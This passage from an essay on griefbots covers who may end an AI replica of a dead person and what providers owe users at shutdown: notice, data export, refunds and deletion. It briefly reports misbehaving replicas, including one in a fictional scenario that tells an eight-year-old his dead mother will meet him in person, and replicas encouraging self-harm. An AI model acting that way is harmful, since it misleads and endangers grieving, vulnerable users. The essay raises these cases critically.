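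2. *My wife and children may talk to it in private. It must not sell them anything, appear in public or take sides in a family argument.* If the company starts inserting advertisements, this clause gives the family grounds to end the replica even if the daughter still enjoys it.

3. *It may write like me and use my voice, but it must not have a face. If the company changes the software, my daughter should try the new version and turn it down if it doesn't seem like me. If that means the replica has to end, let it end.* The last sentence matters because a supplier may withdraw the old model, and then she can't refuse the new one and keep the replica.

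4. *Anything it says about what I want is a guess. Don't take its word for whether to switch it off.* Without this, a daughter who was already finding it hard to stop might ask the replica for permission.

5. *Two years after I die, my daughter should decide whether to keep it. If she doesn't answer, pause it for six months and then delete it. She can stop sooner without giving a reason.* There is no evidence that two years is the right length of time, so he makes it a date for a decision and not a limit. The pause protects her if she has simply missed an email.

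6. *My wife may withdraw this permission on my behalf if anyone breaks these rules, or if she finds that I had changed my mind.* His wife needs a reason, unlike his daughter, because she would be acting for him and not just deciding what to do with her own evenings.

7. *Nobody has to talk to it. When it ends, delete the description of me and the copy of my voice, and keep my texts and voicemails. What my daughter told it is hers.* He can decide what happens to his own words, but her side of the conversations was never his to give away or destroy.

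If he didn't want a replica at all, he would need only a few lines: *Do not make a replica of me. If somebody already has, close it, but give whoever uses it time to say goodbye. Keep my letters.* The second sentence is there in case nobody finds the note until after a replica has been made.

He should leave a copy with his phone and its passcode as well as with his will, because the daughter could build a replica long before anyone reads the will. Barbeau built his in a single night from messages he already had.

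## Who should decide that a replica ends?

If a person leaves written instructions for ending their replica, they have made most of the decision themselves. Few people do this, and someone still has to carry out even careful instructions. By default, that is whoever has the password, who may be the person who finds it hardest to stop using the replica.

### Henry's twenty years

In Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's story about Henry, no living person can stop his replica. Henry paid a fictional company called Stay in advance for twenty years of service. A few days after his funeral, Rebecca and her brother, Simon, each receive an email with a link to the replica.

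Simon wants to grieve in his own way and doesn't click. Stay then sends him reminders, updates, and emails the replica has written in Henry's style. Rebecca does click, and talks to the replica every day until the conversations wear her out. Encouraged by a therapist, and after a long discussion with Simon, she asks Stay to deactivate the replica. The company refuses because Henry bought the subscription, and stopping early would break its contract with him.

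The children can't cancel the replica because it was prepaid, and the only customer who could cancel is dead. If Rebecca had been paying by the month, she could have cancelled her card without anyone asking why.

### Seven claims to decide

Henry has a claim because the replica uses his words and voice. But that claim doesn't oblige his children to talk to the replica, and he can't find out how his gift turned out. If he could see Rebecca dreading the conversation every evening, he might be the first to ask Stay to stop.

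Rebecca has to live with the decision. She knows how the replica affects her evenings, and she is the one who would miss it. Eternos seems to have left the decision to a bereaved user like her. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites a German report that Michael Bommer's replica would belong to his wife, who could decide whether to delete it. But a user who controls the whole replica also controls material that isn't hers, such as messages her brother wrote or recordings a cousin would like to keep. And if Lindemann is right about dependence, a user who relies on a replica to manage her grief may be unable to stop even if she wants to.

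A replica can hurt relatives who never use it. In March 2024, synthetic videos of dead Chinese celebrities circulated on short-video platforms, and one showed Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video taken down. According to Dakota Digital Academy, a replica that makes a dead woman seem repugnant can also harm the people close to her, because outsiders may wonder why they put up with her.

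The relatives' case is weaker when the replica is private. Jessica Pereira's sister doubted that talking to a replica of Jessica was a healthy way for Joshua Barbeau to cope. If her doubt had been enough to close it, he would have lost something that seems to have helped him, because she had a different idea of how to grieve.

An executor is one identifiable person whose job already includes carrying out the dead person's wishes and closing accounts, which would at least give Stay someone to negotiate with. But the job is mainly about property, and owning a dead person's recordings doesn't settle what the owner may do with them. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) quotes Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School, who calls this area of law "deeply unsettled terrain". The executor may also be one of the people in the quarrel, or an heir who hopes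 to make money from the replica.

Only Stay can switch the replica off. A provider may also notice things that a family misses, such as a user who has started talking to the replica for six hours a day. However, the provider may lose a paying customer whenever a replica ends. In Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska complains that providers are making "totally arbitrary decisions of what is acceptable or not". Stay's refusal fits this description. The company presents it as a duty to Henry, but could have offered him a contract that let his children stop.

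Rebecca's therapist earns nothing from the subscription and probably knows more about grief than anyone else involved. But the therapist has heard only Rebecca's side and can't speak for Simon or for Henry's grandchildren.

A regulator can impose a rule that no company would adopt alone. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), a policy brief about AI companions, argues that a company with a safer and less addictive product will lose users to its competitors, so regulation has to set a minimum standard for every company. Companies that make replicas probably face the same pressure. But a regulator has to write one rule for both Rebecca, who wants to stop, and users who don't.

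### Mutual consent

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska respond to the Stay case with the principle of mutual consent. A provider would need the user's explicit agreement, as well as the donor's agreement, before introducing the replica. The replica would stay on its own platform and send no notifications outside it. This would protect people like Simon from what the psychologist Elaine Kasket describes as "being stalked by the dead".

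They also distinguish opting out from retirement. A user who opts out ends her own relationship with the replica, while retirement deletes the replica, either because the person who created it and supplied the data asks for this or because nobody has used it for a set period. Their example of an inactivity rule is Google's, which deletes accounts after at least two years without use.

These rules work well for Simon, because he could say no once and hear nothing more, but they help Rebecca less. She could opt out, but Henry created the replica, so it isn't clear that her request would retire it. It might sit unused for two years before the inactivity rule applied. That delay would matter to Rebecca, who hesitates to cancel partly because she worries about what will happen to the replica afterwards. Letting its users retire a replica together once its creator has died would solve this problem.

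Rebecca and Simon at least agree with each other, but suppose a daughter talks to her father's replica every night and depends on it, while her brother wants it gone. Their father agreed to the replica before he died. Mutual consent favours the daughter, because the donor and the user both agreed and nobody is asking the brother to talk to it.

This seems right if his only complaint is that the replica is morbid. He couldn't stop her from rereading their father's letters for that reason either. But he might have a better complaint. The company may have built the replica partly from a family group chat in which he told their father about his divorce, and he never agreed to that. Or his sister may come to Sunday lunch and announce that Dad thinks they should sell the house. In both cases the replica affects him even though he has never opened it, so a principle about who talks to the replica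 doesn't address his complaint.

### A right to be heard

In Shi and DiFranzo's view, the authority to make a dead person speak is spread among the people and records the replica draws on, the provider, and the audiences it reaches, and it changes over time. They call this relational authority. A donor's initial permission doesn't settle what should happen when the replica gets a new model, passes to another relative or appears in public.

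Their clearest example is a dog that two people looked after together. After it dies, one of them uploads photographs and descriptions of its routines to a memorial service, which generates messages in the dog's voice. The other is happy with the photographs but rejects the messages. Asking whether the dog consented doesn't help settle the disagreement, and the account shows only who uploaded the material. None of the 17 services for dead pets in their audit of 93 products explained how it would handle such a disagreement.

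The practical part of their proposal is affected-party standing, a right to object and have the provider review the objection. People have a plausible claim to it in any of these situations:

- The replica uses their own data or likeness, or records they shared with the dead person.
- They helped care for the dead person or animal.
- They are family or have a role in the estate.
- They have come across the replica directly, as Qiao's father did.

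The provider must accept an objection, preserve the disputed material, say on whose authority the replica exists, and explain its decision. Deleting a whole memorial whenever somebody objects could harm the account holder, so not everyone with standing gets a veto. The remedy should fit the complaint. For instance, a provider might remove one photograph, or pause a cloned voice while it checks who authorised it.

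Under this procedure, the brother could probably have his messages about the divorce removed from the replica. It would not resolve his complaint about Sunday lunch, which is about his sister quoting their father, because no change to the software can stop her. Qiao's father would have a much stronger case for complete removal, because the video was public and a stranger made it.

Spitale and Germani suggest a stronger power, a family veto over what a replica says. This might work where the family agrees. In a divided family, if every member had a veto, the relative quickest to take offense would decide what the others may hear. Giving the veto to only one member would again raise the problem of choosing that person.

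Standing determines who may object, but not who should win. Shi and DiFranzo want providers to state who makes the decision and whether anyone can appeal, but a provider that reviews a complaint about a paying customer has an interest in the result. They also suggest that affected people may have a claim to notice, which is awkward for private replicas. If Project December had been obliged to notify Pereira's family, it would have revealed something Barbeau had kept to himself. It makes more sense for a provider to hear relatives who come forward than to look for them. Shi and DiFranzo leave the effects of such reviews for later research, so a formal complaint could still make a family quarrel worse.

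### Leaving a replica and ending it

Rebecca wants to stop talking to the replica, which is entirely her own decision. She also wants Stay to switch it off, which would affect anyone else who might use it, including Henry's grandchildren. A rule could treat these decisions separately by letting anyone stop their own contact at once, without giving a reason. It would require reversible steps before irreversible ones, and more than one person's agreement to delete the replica for everybody.

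This works well for Stay. Simon never has to respond, and Rebecca can leave today. They can then ask the company to pause the replica until the grandchildren are older, or to delete it if they are both sure. The company can settle the money for the unused part of Henry's twenty years with his estate.

Requiring a second person to agree before a user can delete a replica works badly for someone on their own. Barbeau was the only user of Pereira's replica, and the obvious people for him to ask were her relatives, who didn't know it existed. A widow with no close family might have nobody to ask. In these cases, the user could decide twice. The provider would block their access to the replica when they first asked for deletion, then delete it a month later if they still wanted that. The delay would protect them from a decision made in a moment of distress without requiring them to explain themselves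 to anyone.

In a larger family, the rule could let two people overrule a third. If the brother persuades their mother, they have the two votes needed to delete the replica that the daughter talks to every night. One of the two required votes should therefore be the daughter's. This gives her something close to a veto, which seems justified for a private replica, because she would suffer most from its deletion and the others can usually get what they need from a remedy short of deletion.

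But her veto can't override a written refusal from their father. Otherwise, she could keep his replica running forever by withholding her agreement. His refusal should be enough to start the replica's retirement, even if everyone in the family wants to keep it running.

Reversible steps can also do harm. A company can pause a replica and restart it unchanged six weeks later, but a daughter who can't get to sleep without hearing her father's voice would have to spend those weeks without it, and might feel she was losing him a second time. If every objection triggered a pause, her brother could cut her off whenever he liked by filing a complaint. During a review, the provider should suspend only the disputed part, such as the group chat, and leave her other conversations alone.

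One person's departure can change the replica for everyone else. NYU Tandon's Julia Stoyanovich recommends a separate version for each user, which would let the brother delete his own without affecting his sister's. But if he has been paying for both, hers will stop when he stops paying. If the company made the voice model from voicemails their father left on the brother's phone, withdrawing them might leave her version without a voice. He is clearly entitled to withdraw messages he wrote, but his right to withdraw the voicemails is less clear, because the words are their father's and he only received them. The rule doesn't settle who should prevail, though it would be decent to give her time to take over the payments or look for other recordings.

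With these changes, the rule looks like this:

| Step | Who may take it | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one's own contact | Anyone, at once | None, unless that person was paying |
| Withdraw one's own messages or photographs | Whoever wrote them or appears in them | The likeness may get worse |
| Pause a private replica for everyone | All its current users together | Future users have to wait |
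| Delete a private replica for everyone | The main user and one other person, or a sole user who asks twice | Nobody can use it again |
| Retire a replica the donor refused | Anyone who can show the refusal | Users lose it, after time to prepare |

The amended rule still favours continuing. If the daughter never agrees to an ending, her brother can complain about particular material but can't close a replica that their father accepted. That is hard on him, especially if they live in the same house and he can hear the replica through the wall. The family could ask her to use headphones, but a rule about this that a company could enforce would be difficult to write.

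### Ending a replica for the user's own good

Under this rule, the daughter could keep her replica even if everyone around her thought it was ruining her life. Lindemann's proposal to classify replicas as medical devices would take much of that choice away from her.

Under Lindemann's proposal, providers would first have to test replicas in several phases to show that they don't harm users and that they help people with prolonged grief disorder. Only people with that diagnosis could then use one, under the supervision of a psychologist or psychiatrist. The supervisor would limit the conversations so that the replica didn't become the patient's only way of feeling close to the dead person. Recently bereaved people would have no access. Lindemann also expects the stricter rules on patient data to prevent hidden advertising.

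Requiring the diagnosis for access would exclude most mourners. According to *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, about 9.8% of people develop the disorder after a natural death, and 49% after an unnatural or traumatic one. Those who qualified might have a reason to fear getting better, because they would lose access once they no longer had the diagnosis.

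The proposal is even harder to apply to people who already have replicas. Lindemann warns that a sudden stop would be extremely distressing and could make users feel they were back at an earlier stage of grief. If a government adopted her rule overnight, it would suddenly cut off every user without a diagnosis. The rule would need a long transition for existing users, and her paper doesn't describe one.

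Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska call the proposal "too narrow and too restrictive" because it concerns only replicas meant to help people process grief. In their MaNana story, Bianca makes a replica of her grandmother seven years after her grandmother died, when Bianca is no longer grieving. A service that sells companionship and entertainment could fall outside a rule about treating grief, although its users might need protection too.

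They would rather have providers explain the risks before the first conversation, much as broadcasters warn people with photosensitive epilepsy, and make clear that the replica isn't conscious or alive. Warnings leave the choice with the user but do little for someone who already depends on a replica, and they might not have kept Rebecca from becoming exhausted.

Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* that a regulator would also struggle to decide which products to cover. Project December openly offers conversations with the dead. Replika is a companion app that doesn't advertise this use, but an earlier interview study found that it was one of the two services people used most often to imitate someone who had died. It would be odd to treat all of Replika as a medical device because some customers use it this way.

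American regulators face a similar difficulty with chatbots that people use for their mental health. In November 2025, an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered whether such chatbots should count as medical devices. Reason's *Why does the FDA want to regulate AI wellness apps?* (2025) objected that many of them are useful wellness apps and not devices by any reasonable definition. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) gives a good answer to this objection. It reports that people regularly use chatbots as mental health tools whatever the developers call them, and that many developers choose words such as "companionship" to avoid being classified as devices. A rule that depends on what developers call their products would therefore miss many of the replicas that worry Lindemann.

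Hatherley and colleagues also object to some critics' assumption that grieving people can't tell fiction from reality, calling it "both infantilising and empirically unsupported". One of their own examples is less reassuring. Rebecca Nolan was wary of the replica she was building of her father, but when she learned that her mother was dying, part of her hoped that if the replica succeeded, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

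Even if they are right about most mourners, this addresses only the worry that users will believe the dead person is really there. Someone can know exactly what a replica is and still be unable to give it up, just as smokers can know what cigarettes are and still be unable to quit. On addiction, Hatherley and colleagues say that medicine already uses addictive drugs and manages the risk through regulation. That is a good reason not to ban replicas from therapy, but it hardly supports leaving users to manage on their own.

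Their account of therapy suggests a better way to help. They imagine Eric, a man in his twenties whose mother has died of cancer. In one version, he makes a replica of her on his own, and it comforts him. In another, he starts spending several hours a day with it, seeks therapy, and works with the therapist towards a healthy separation. In a third, the therapist suggests the replica and asks him to keep a journal of how he feels during and after each conversation. Therapists could also arrange what the paper calls "soft goodbyes", in which a patient talks to a replica early in grief and then gradually less often.

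The therapist helps Eric give up the replica at his request, which is very different from a therapist, a provider or a brother ending it over his objections. At present there is little justification for doing that to a competent adult. No study shows that taking away a replica helps its user grieve, and there are good reasons to expect that it would hurt them.

The strongest argument for intervening is that a dependent user may want to stop but be unable to. Other people can help her stop without overruling her. A regulator can require providers to make leaving easy. The daughter can also set limits for herself while she feels strong, for example by asking the provider to allow three conversations a week and to make her wait several days before raising the number. Barbeau's credits had a similar effect, although Jason Rohrer chose the system and Barbeau chose only how many to spend.

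In an emergency, such as when a replica starts encouraging its user to kill herself, the provider should stop the conversation immediately. The provider can decide afterwards, with her and whoever is helping her, whether the replica should continue.

### When the user is a child

In another of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's stories, an invented service called Paren't lets a child talk to a replica of a dead parent. Sam is eight. His mother, Anna, has been ill since he was four, and she and his father, John, have hidden from him how serious her illness is. Before she dies, she uploads her messages, photographs, videos and recordings, and trains the replica by talking to it and adjusting its answers. After the funeral, John tells Sam that his mother has gone to a better place but that he can chat with her online whenever he likes.

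John thinks it is going well. He doesn't notice that when Sam talks about Anna in the past tense, the replica corrects him and says, "Mom will always be there for you." Later it begins to describe meeting him in person.

Anna and John agreed to this replica, and Sam was probably delighted. But at eight he can't give the kind of consent that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska have in mind, particularly when nobody has explained to him what he is talking to. They cite Sherry Turkle's research, in which children treated interactive toys as "alive enough" to befriend, and work by Jesse Bering and colleagues suggesting that even very young children believe the mind can survive the body's death. A replica that promises to visit would reinforce that belief.

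They recommend limiting replicas to adults, though they want more research on the exact age. In Science News, Nowaczyk-Basińska defends this as a precaution, arguing that the most vulnerable people should have the most protection if nobody can prove that the technology is harmless. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) makes a similar case for barring minors from AI companions. Very little is known about how replicas affect children, so a ban might deprive some of them of real comfort. It is still the safer policy for new users, because the alternative is to rely on parents to notice trouble, and John missed it even though he was a caring father.

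However, age is a crude measure of vulnerability. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also worry about people with learning disabilities or mental health conditions, many of whom are adults. A blanket ban would treat all of them as incapable of deciding. It would be fairer to assess whether each person understands what the replica is and can stop using it, with help from someone they already trust.

An age limit is also meant to prevent children from starting to use a replica. If a provider applied one to existing accounts, Sam could lose his mother's voice overnight. John should make the decision about Sam's replica after listening to Sam and getting advice from someone who works with bereaved children. He has good reason to end it soon, because it is telling Sam that he will see his mother again. Since Anna wanted to comfort Sam, John also has a reason to keep her recordings until Sam is old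 enough to choose what to do with them.

Sam should be able to stop talking to the replica at any age. If he tells John next week that he wants to stop, John should let him, even though Anna spent some of her last months making the replica for him.

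## What does a company owe before it switches a replica off?

Sam's father, John, can keep Anna's recordings only if the company gives them to him. Paren't is invented, but real providers can also end a conversation that a user depends on, and they may hold the only copy of something a dead person made.

### Where a company's duties come from

Some duties come from what the company promised. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy found that HereAfter and Almaya both stressed that their archives would last "forever", while Séance AI's conversations were not meant to last. A customer who pays for one séance has little to complain about if the site closes a month later. But HereAfter also sold plans for a single up-front payment, and customers who chose one had good reason to expect many years of service. Knox and colleagues mention Eternime, a now-defunct start-up that tried to make replicas that would "live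 forever".

A company can also owe people something it never promised. Suppose a woman drives her neighbour to dialysis every week for a year. She never agreed to continue, but she would wrong him if she stopped without warning, because she had let him stop looking for other ways to get there. A provider invites similar reliance when it encourages a mourner to talk to a replica of her father every night. A company that runs a general companion app may not know that one of its characters imitates somebody's dead cousin, so it has done less to invite that reliance. But it does know that people grow attached to its characters, and that is enough for it to owe all of them a warning.

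The provider also has information and control that the user lacks. A daughter can't see that the company is running out of money or that its supplier is about to retire a model, and she can't keep her father's replica running herself. She will have time to prepare only if the company warns her.

The strongest reason to think a company owes users something before it switches off a replica is that it holds material they can't replace. A photo lab that closes has to return its customers' negatives, even if it never promised to stay in business and the customers should have collected them months ago. The replica company has the same duty, whether or not the replica was good for its user and however much she used it.

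Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing someone's situation with what it would have been without the AI companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. When a provider closes, a user inevitably loses the conversations, but the company may still be able to return her grandmother's voicemails. If it could have returned them and didn't, it has harmed her by the second comparison, even if it had every right to close.

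### What a company does not owe

None of this obliges a company to run a replica forever. A duty to run it for as long as anybody wanted it could outlast the user, her children and every employee. No start-up could honestly accept that duty, so only companies that didn't intend to keep their word would enter the business.

Insolvency limits the duties further. Creditors have claims on whatever money a bankrupt company has left, and a court may not let the company spend it on farewells. A company therefore has to meet any duty that costs money while it is still solvent. StoryFile announced its fallback plan for families only after it had filed for bankruptcy.

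A company can also do wrong by keeping a replica going. If it learns that its replicas are encouraging users to harm themselves, it should stop the conversations at once, because another three months of them would make things worse. It should still return the recordings. A company could abuse this exception by falsely claiming that its product is dangerous to avoid paying for an orderly closure, so it should have to explain what it found. If the worry is only that users have become too attached, stopping overnight is a poor remedy, since the most attached users would suffer most.

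### Notice and a last period of access

Research on AI companions suggests that warning and practical help make an ending easier, but it doesn't show how much warning people need. Someone who visits a replica once a month could learn of a 30-day notice with only a day or two left. Ninety days would be a reasonable minimum for a planned closure, because it gives occasional users time to find out, save what they want and decide whether to talk to the replica again.

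StoryFile's *Terms of Service* (2024) offer much less. The company must give customers 30 days' notice before it raises its fees, but it may stop providing all or part of the service "at any time in our sole discretion", so customers are not guaranteed the same warning before they lose a dead relative's interviews.

The notice also has to reach the right person. Henry paid for his own replica, so a notice sent only to the customer would go to a dead man's inbox. A provider can avoid this by asking for a second contact at the start and displaying the notice inside the service. It should write only to people the donor or user has named, so that it doesn't reveal a private replica to the rest of the family.

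A struggling company has a reason to delay warning its users. If it announces that it may close, customers will stop paying, investors will leave, and it will certainly close. A start-up can't reasonably be expected to make an announcement every time it is short of money. But it can work out what 90 days of notice would cost and announce the closure before its funds fall below that amount. If a supplier gives it only 30 days' notice, it should tell users that day rather than wait three weeks while it looks for a substitute.

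During the notice period, the replica should work as usual and the company should stop charging for it. If it kept charging, it would be making money from people's wish to say goodbye, and could be tempted to sell them a last phone call. Once the language model is no longer available, the company can at least keep the archive open. Memories, which hosts memorial pages, promises to keep static copies of them online for 24 months if it closes. A provider of generative replicas could do the same with the source material and transcripts, which would cost much less than keeping the replica running.

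### Export that a family can use

A family should be able to open the files a company gives them on an ordinary computer, without the company's software. That means standard audio, video, photo and text files rather than a database dump that only a programmer can read. Memories offers its pages as web files that a family can put on its own site. Project December's export function produced images of the chat, according to Nieman Storyboard. The images are easy to read and show the conversations as they looked on screen, but searching hundreds of them for one sentence would be slow. Including the plain text as well would have made the chat searchable.

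The timing of exports also matters. Remento (2025), which records family stories, lets customers download every story, recording and photograph at any time. HereAfter promised a download if it had to shut down, and its closing notice invites account holders to write in for their recordings. This is a good sign, but somebody at the company has to answer the emails. A download button available from the first day requires much less of a failing company, and a family that has already used it needs nothing more from the company.

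A provider has good reasons not to export everything to everyone. It must check that the person asking is entitled to the material, or it could give a dead man's messages to a stranger. If the replica was built partly from a family group chat, a brother's messages about his divorce shouldn't go to his sister merely because she holds the account, though she can keep her own copy of the chat.

It is harder to decide whether the company should release the voice model. Bardo, a service that makes avatars from people's data, tells customers that they own their avatars but forbids exporting them. That ownership is of little use once the service has shut down. But anyone who obtained a copy of the father's voice model could fake his voice saying anything, including on the phone to his widow's bank. The company should release the model only if he agreed to that while he was alive. The family can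 keep his voicemails either way.

### Refunds and money in reserve

Refunds are the simplest duty for a monthly subscription, because the company owes at most the unused part of the month. Long prepayments are harder. If Stay closed five years into the twenty Henry prepaid, it should return to his estate three quarters of what he paid for running the replica. A refund can't be calculated this way when a customer made a single payment for a service with no stated end. Companies that sell such plans should state how many years the payment covers, so that everyone knows what the company owes if it closes early.

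StoryFile's terms cap most claims at six months' fees and exclude liability for lost data. Even a full refund would be poor compensation for losing a recording of someone who has died, so a company that refunds a customer must still return the recording.

A company needs money to shut down its replicas in an orderly way. Suppose a provider has 2,000 users and spends $5 a month on each replica. Ninety days of free service would cost $30,000, or $15 a user, plus the wages of whoever keeps the system running. The company could easily set aside $15 from each customer's first payments, but it would struggle to find $30,000 in the week it runs out of cash. It would also need to keep the reserve in a separate account or trust that its creditors can't claim, because money in its ordinary bank account would be the first to be spent or claimed.

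A company can also put its software in escrow, which means an independent firm holds a copy of the code and releases it if the company fails. This could work well for recorded interviews, which need only a program that matches questions to clips. It would do less for a generative replica, because the code in escrow would not include a language model that the company only rented. Somebody would also have to install and maintain the software, as the parents who took on OpenMoxie found.

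Small providers may be unable to afford either kind of reserve. OriginTwin's *Terms of Service* describe a "small operation" that lets people chosen by the customer talk to a "twin" after the customer's death, and that is free during early access. Requiring a trust fund from a service with no income would probably close it. Such a provider can still offer a permanent download button and warn customers clearly that the service may shut down.

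### Moving a replica, and the companies behind the provider

If another company will take over the replicas, moving them would spare users the loss. But the provider should not move anyone's replica automatically. For example, a father may have agreed to let only one company imitate him, and the new one might put advertisements in his replies. His daughter may also prefer to let the replica end. The provider should ask her first, pass on any conditions her father set, and return the source material whether or not she agrees.

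StoryFile lets customers download their own material, but its terms forbid them to host the interactive videos on another platform without written permission. This rule is understandable while the company still sells the technology. Once the service ends, the rule mainly prevents a widow from using her husband's interviews as he intended. The company should grant permission in advance for customers to host the videos elsewhere if it closes.

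A provider's ability to keep its promises also depends on its arrangements with its suppliers. Séance AI, for example, used GPT-4, so OpenAI could end its conversations by retiring that model. OpenAI's policy in 2023, as Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska report it, required a chatbot simulating another person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated". The policy covered which replicas could exist, and it would not have helped a mourner when OpenAI withdrew the model.

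Ideally, a provider's contract with its model supplier would guarantee several months' notice before a model was retired, and let existing replicas keep using it during that time even if the supplier refused new ones. A start-up with a few thousand users is unlikely to get such terms from one of the world's largest technology companies. But it can test a second model before it needs one, or use a model whose weights it can download and keep. With its own copy, the provider can keep running the model after the supplier retires it, but must pay for the computers itself.

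The supplier owes something too, though less, because it usually doesn't know who the mourners are and has made them no promises. But it does know that businesses have built on its model, and giving them several months to prepare is a much smaller burden on the supplier than an abrupt withdrawal is on their users.

### When an update is an ending

A company can end the replica a user knew without closing the service or deleting any files. For example, a daughter may rely on a replica of her father that teases her. If a new model makes it earnest and she cannot return to the old version, she has lost what she relied on, even though her account is still active. The company therefore owes her the same before such an update as it would before switching the replica off.

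Most updates don't amount to switching a replica off. A company might repair a login page or speed up replies without changing how a user's replica of her father talks. Some replicas also change by design. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy describe You, Only Virtual's replicas as evolving over time, so a user expects some change from her own conversations. It's much less reasonable to expect her to accept a different manner overnight because the company has changed suppliers.

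It can be hard to predict which changes will matter. When Kidd and Nieto McAvoy made a replica of one of themselves, the person meant to use it complained that the voice was "too posh" and had the wrong accent. An engineer comparing audio quality might have noticed nothing wrong. A company could send the same past messages to the old and new models and ask people who know the replica to compare the answers. If they can easily tell which is which, or say that one doesn't seem like the same person, the company should treat the change as the end of the replica.

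The company should then give the daughter notice, let her try the new version, and keep the old one running for as long as the supplier allows. If she rejects the new version, she should be able to retire the replica on the same terms as if the company had closed, including export and a refund. Warning users before every minor update could upset them needlessly, as the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests. Urgent safety fixes can't wait for a notice period, but the company can explain them afterwards.

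The donor also has an interest in this. Success magazine reports a recommendation that companies not depict people as radically different from the bot they signed up for. This would stop a company from turning the dry, reserved replica a man had approved into a chatty one. It would not prevent a smaller change, such as a new way of saying goodnight, that he might not have minded but that could upset his daughter, so the company needs to consider both of them.

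### What companies disclose in public

A mourner choosing a service can seldom find out how that service would end. Shi and DiFranzo examined what 93 products disclosed to people before they signed up. They found the products through fixed sets of web searches, app stores, product directories and academic papers, and stopped looking for more on 30 April 2026. One researcher read each product's public pages, including its terms, privacy policy, prices and help pages, and classified them using a list of questions.

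The sample covers more than replicas of the dead. It includes 29 services that offer some kind of digital afterlife for people, 24 static memorial sites and 17 services for dead pets. The other 23 are tools that could supply a replica's voice or personality, such as companion platforms. Shi and DiFranzo called information "thin" if it was missing, ambiguous or generic, or if the outcome depended on someone making a request.

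| Information classed as thin | All 93 products | Dead people (53) | Dead pets (17) | Related tools (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to delete or export material | 77 | 45 | 12 | 20 |
| How to object and get a remedy | 82 | 49 | 15 | 18 |
| Who agreed to the replica or had authority to make it | 82 | 51 | 17 | 14 |
| What the output is based on | 44 | 19 | 6 | 19 |

All 24 static memorials and 27 of the 29 digital afterlife services did little to establish consent. Across the whole sample, 53 products relied on the word of whoever uploaded the material, and only 14 were mainly for people recording or creating something of themselves. A relative who objected would usually have found a general reporting form (52 products), an email address (12) or nothing (18). Only 11 products described a clearer procedure for reporting impersonation or requesting removal.

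The figures on export and deletion are the most relevant to retirement. Only 15 products clearly offered data export, while 53 offered it in part and 25 showed no export option. Users could delete their data on request at 53 products and by closing their account at 16. Whether they could delete it was unclear at 15, and nine showed no way to delete anything.

The total of 77 therefore doesn't mean that 77 companies refuse to delete or return people's data. A company that deletes everything within an hour of receiving an email could still count as thin, because the customer has to ask and the public pages don't explain what happens next.

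The audit covers only public documents. Shi and DiFranzo did not open accounts, ask for deletions or interview anyone, so companies may treat their customers better or worse than their websites and terms suggest. Only one person did the classifying, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed. The searches were mainly in English and favoured products with stable websites, so they probably missed small services and those that had already closed. When Shi and DiFranzo left out 20 products about which they had low confidence, the proportions hardly changed, and 58 of the remaining 73 had thin documentation on deletion or export.

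Shi and DiFranzo argue that providers' public pages matter because a brother or former partner can't see the settings inside somebody else's account. This is convincing for relatives. An account holder can see those settings and may find a good export button, but only after signing up, and by then she may already have uploaded her father's voicemails. Providers could meet Shi and DiFranzo's request at almost no cost by stating publicly whether users could retrieve their recordings, transcripts and configuration, and move the replica elsewhere, if the service closed or changed its model.

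Much can depend on the wording of a service's terms. Echo4Ever's *Terms of Service* (2026) govern an online vault of personal material. StoryFile holds interactive interviews, and OriginTwin offers a conversational twin.

| | StoryFile | Echo4Ever | OriginTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| If payments stop | May suspend access five days after a warning | Locks the vault at once, and may close the account after six months | Free during early access |
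| Getting material back | "Reasonable efforts" to make it available for 30 days | A data-return period after the account closes | An export before the service ends |

OriginTwin makes the clearest promise but may have the least money to keep it. StoryFile's promise is weaker, and it is further limited to customers whose service ended for some reason other than their own breach. A widow who had missed a payment might not qualify for the download. These terms cover StoryFile's Conversa platform, and a separate signed agreement overrides them, so a family with an older contract may have better or worse rights.

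### What happens to the data afterwards

After a company switches a replica off, it still holds the source material. It should return this material to whoever is entitled to it, confirm that the files open, and then delete its own copies. StoryFile's terms don't require it to delete stored data when a contract ends. They also give the company a perpetual licence to use a customer's material, including the name, voice and likeness in it, in connection with the customer's videos. StoryFile could therefore still show a customer in a video years after he had cancelled his account and died. If a company needs a licence only to provide the service, the licence should end when the service does.

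Deleting recordings of a dead person does not delete the voice model made from them, so a company should tell customers what happens to both. Akifukaku, a small service that creates what it calls sanctuaries, lets users either archive a sanctuary or permanently remove their account, sanctuaries, chat histories and voice samples. That distinction is useful, and the list is more specific than most. But the list omits the voice model, which might or might not count as part of the sanctuary.

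The **conversation logs** may reveal more about the living than about the dead. When someone speaks to a StoryFile video, the company doesn't keep the voice recording after processing it, but it may keep the transcript and use it to develop its speech recognition and artificial intelligence. A widow's questions to her husband's replica could therefore stay on the company's servers after the replica is switched off. Deleting the transcripts would not remove what a general model had already learned from them, so the safest course is not to train on them without her clear permission.

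Other companies may have copies too. Bardo sends customers' data to OpenAI, Groq, Deepgram and Google, and warns that these firms may store or use it under their own terms. If a provider deletes its own files but can't get its suppliers to delete theirs, the deletion is incomplete. The provider should tell users which companies received their data and what each has agreed to delete.

Backups let a user recover her mother's replica if she deletes it in a bad week and regrets it, but a replica the family believes is gone could also reappear when an engineer restores an old server. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that companies explain how long deletion takes and what happens to backups, public copies and anything generated from the data. Deleting the backups on a fixed date, say 60 days after the request, would give the user time to change her mind and then let her rely on the deletion.

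A sale can undo these protections if the buyer has other plans for the data. StoryFile's current terms let the company transfer its rights and obligations to anyone without customers' consent. Customers need the company's written consent to transfer theirs, so a dying man can't be sure of passing his contract to his wife.

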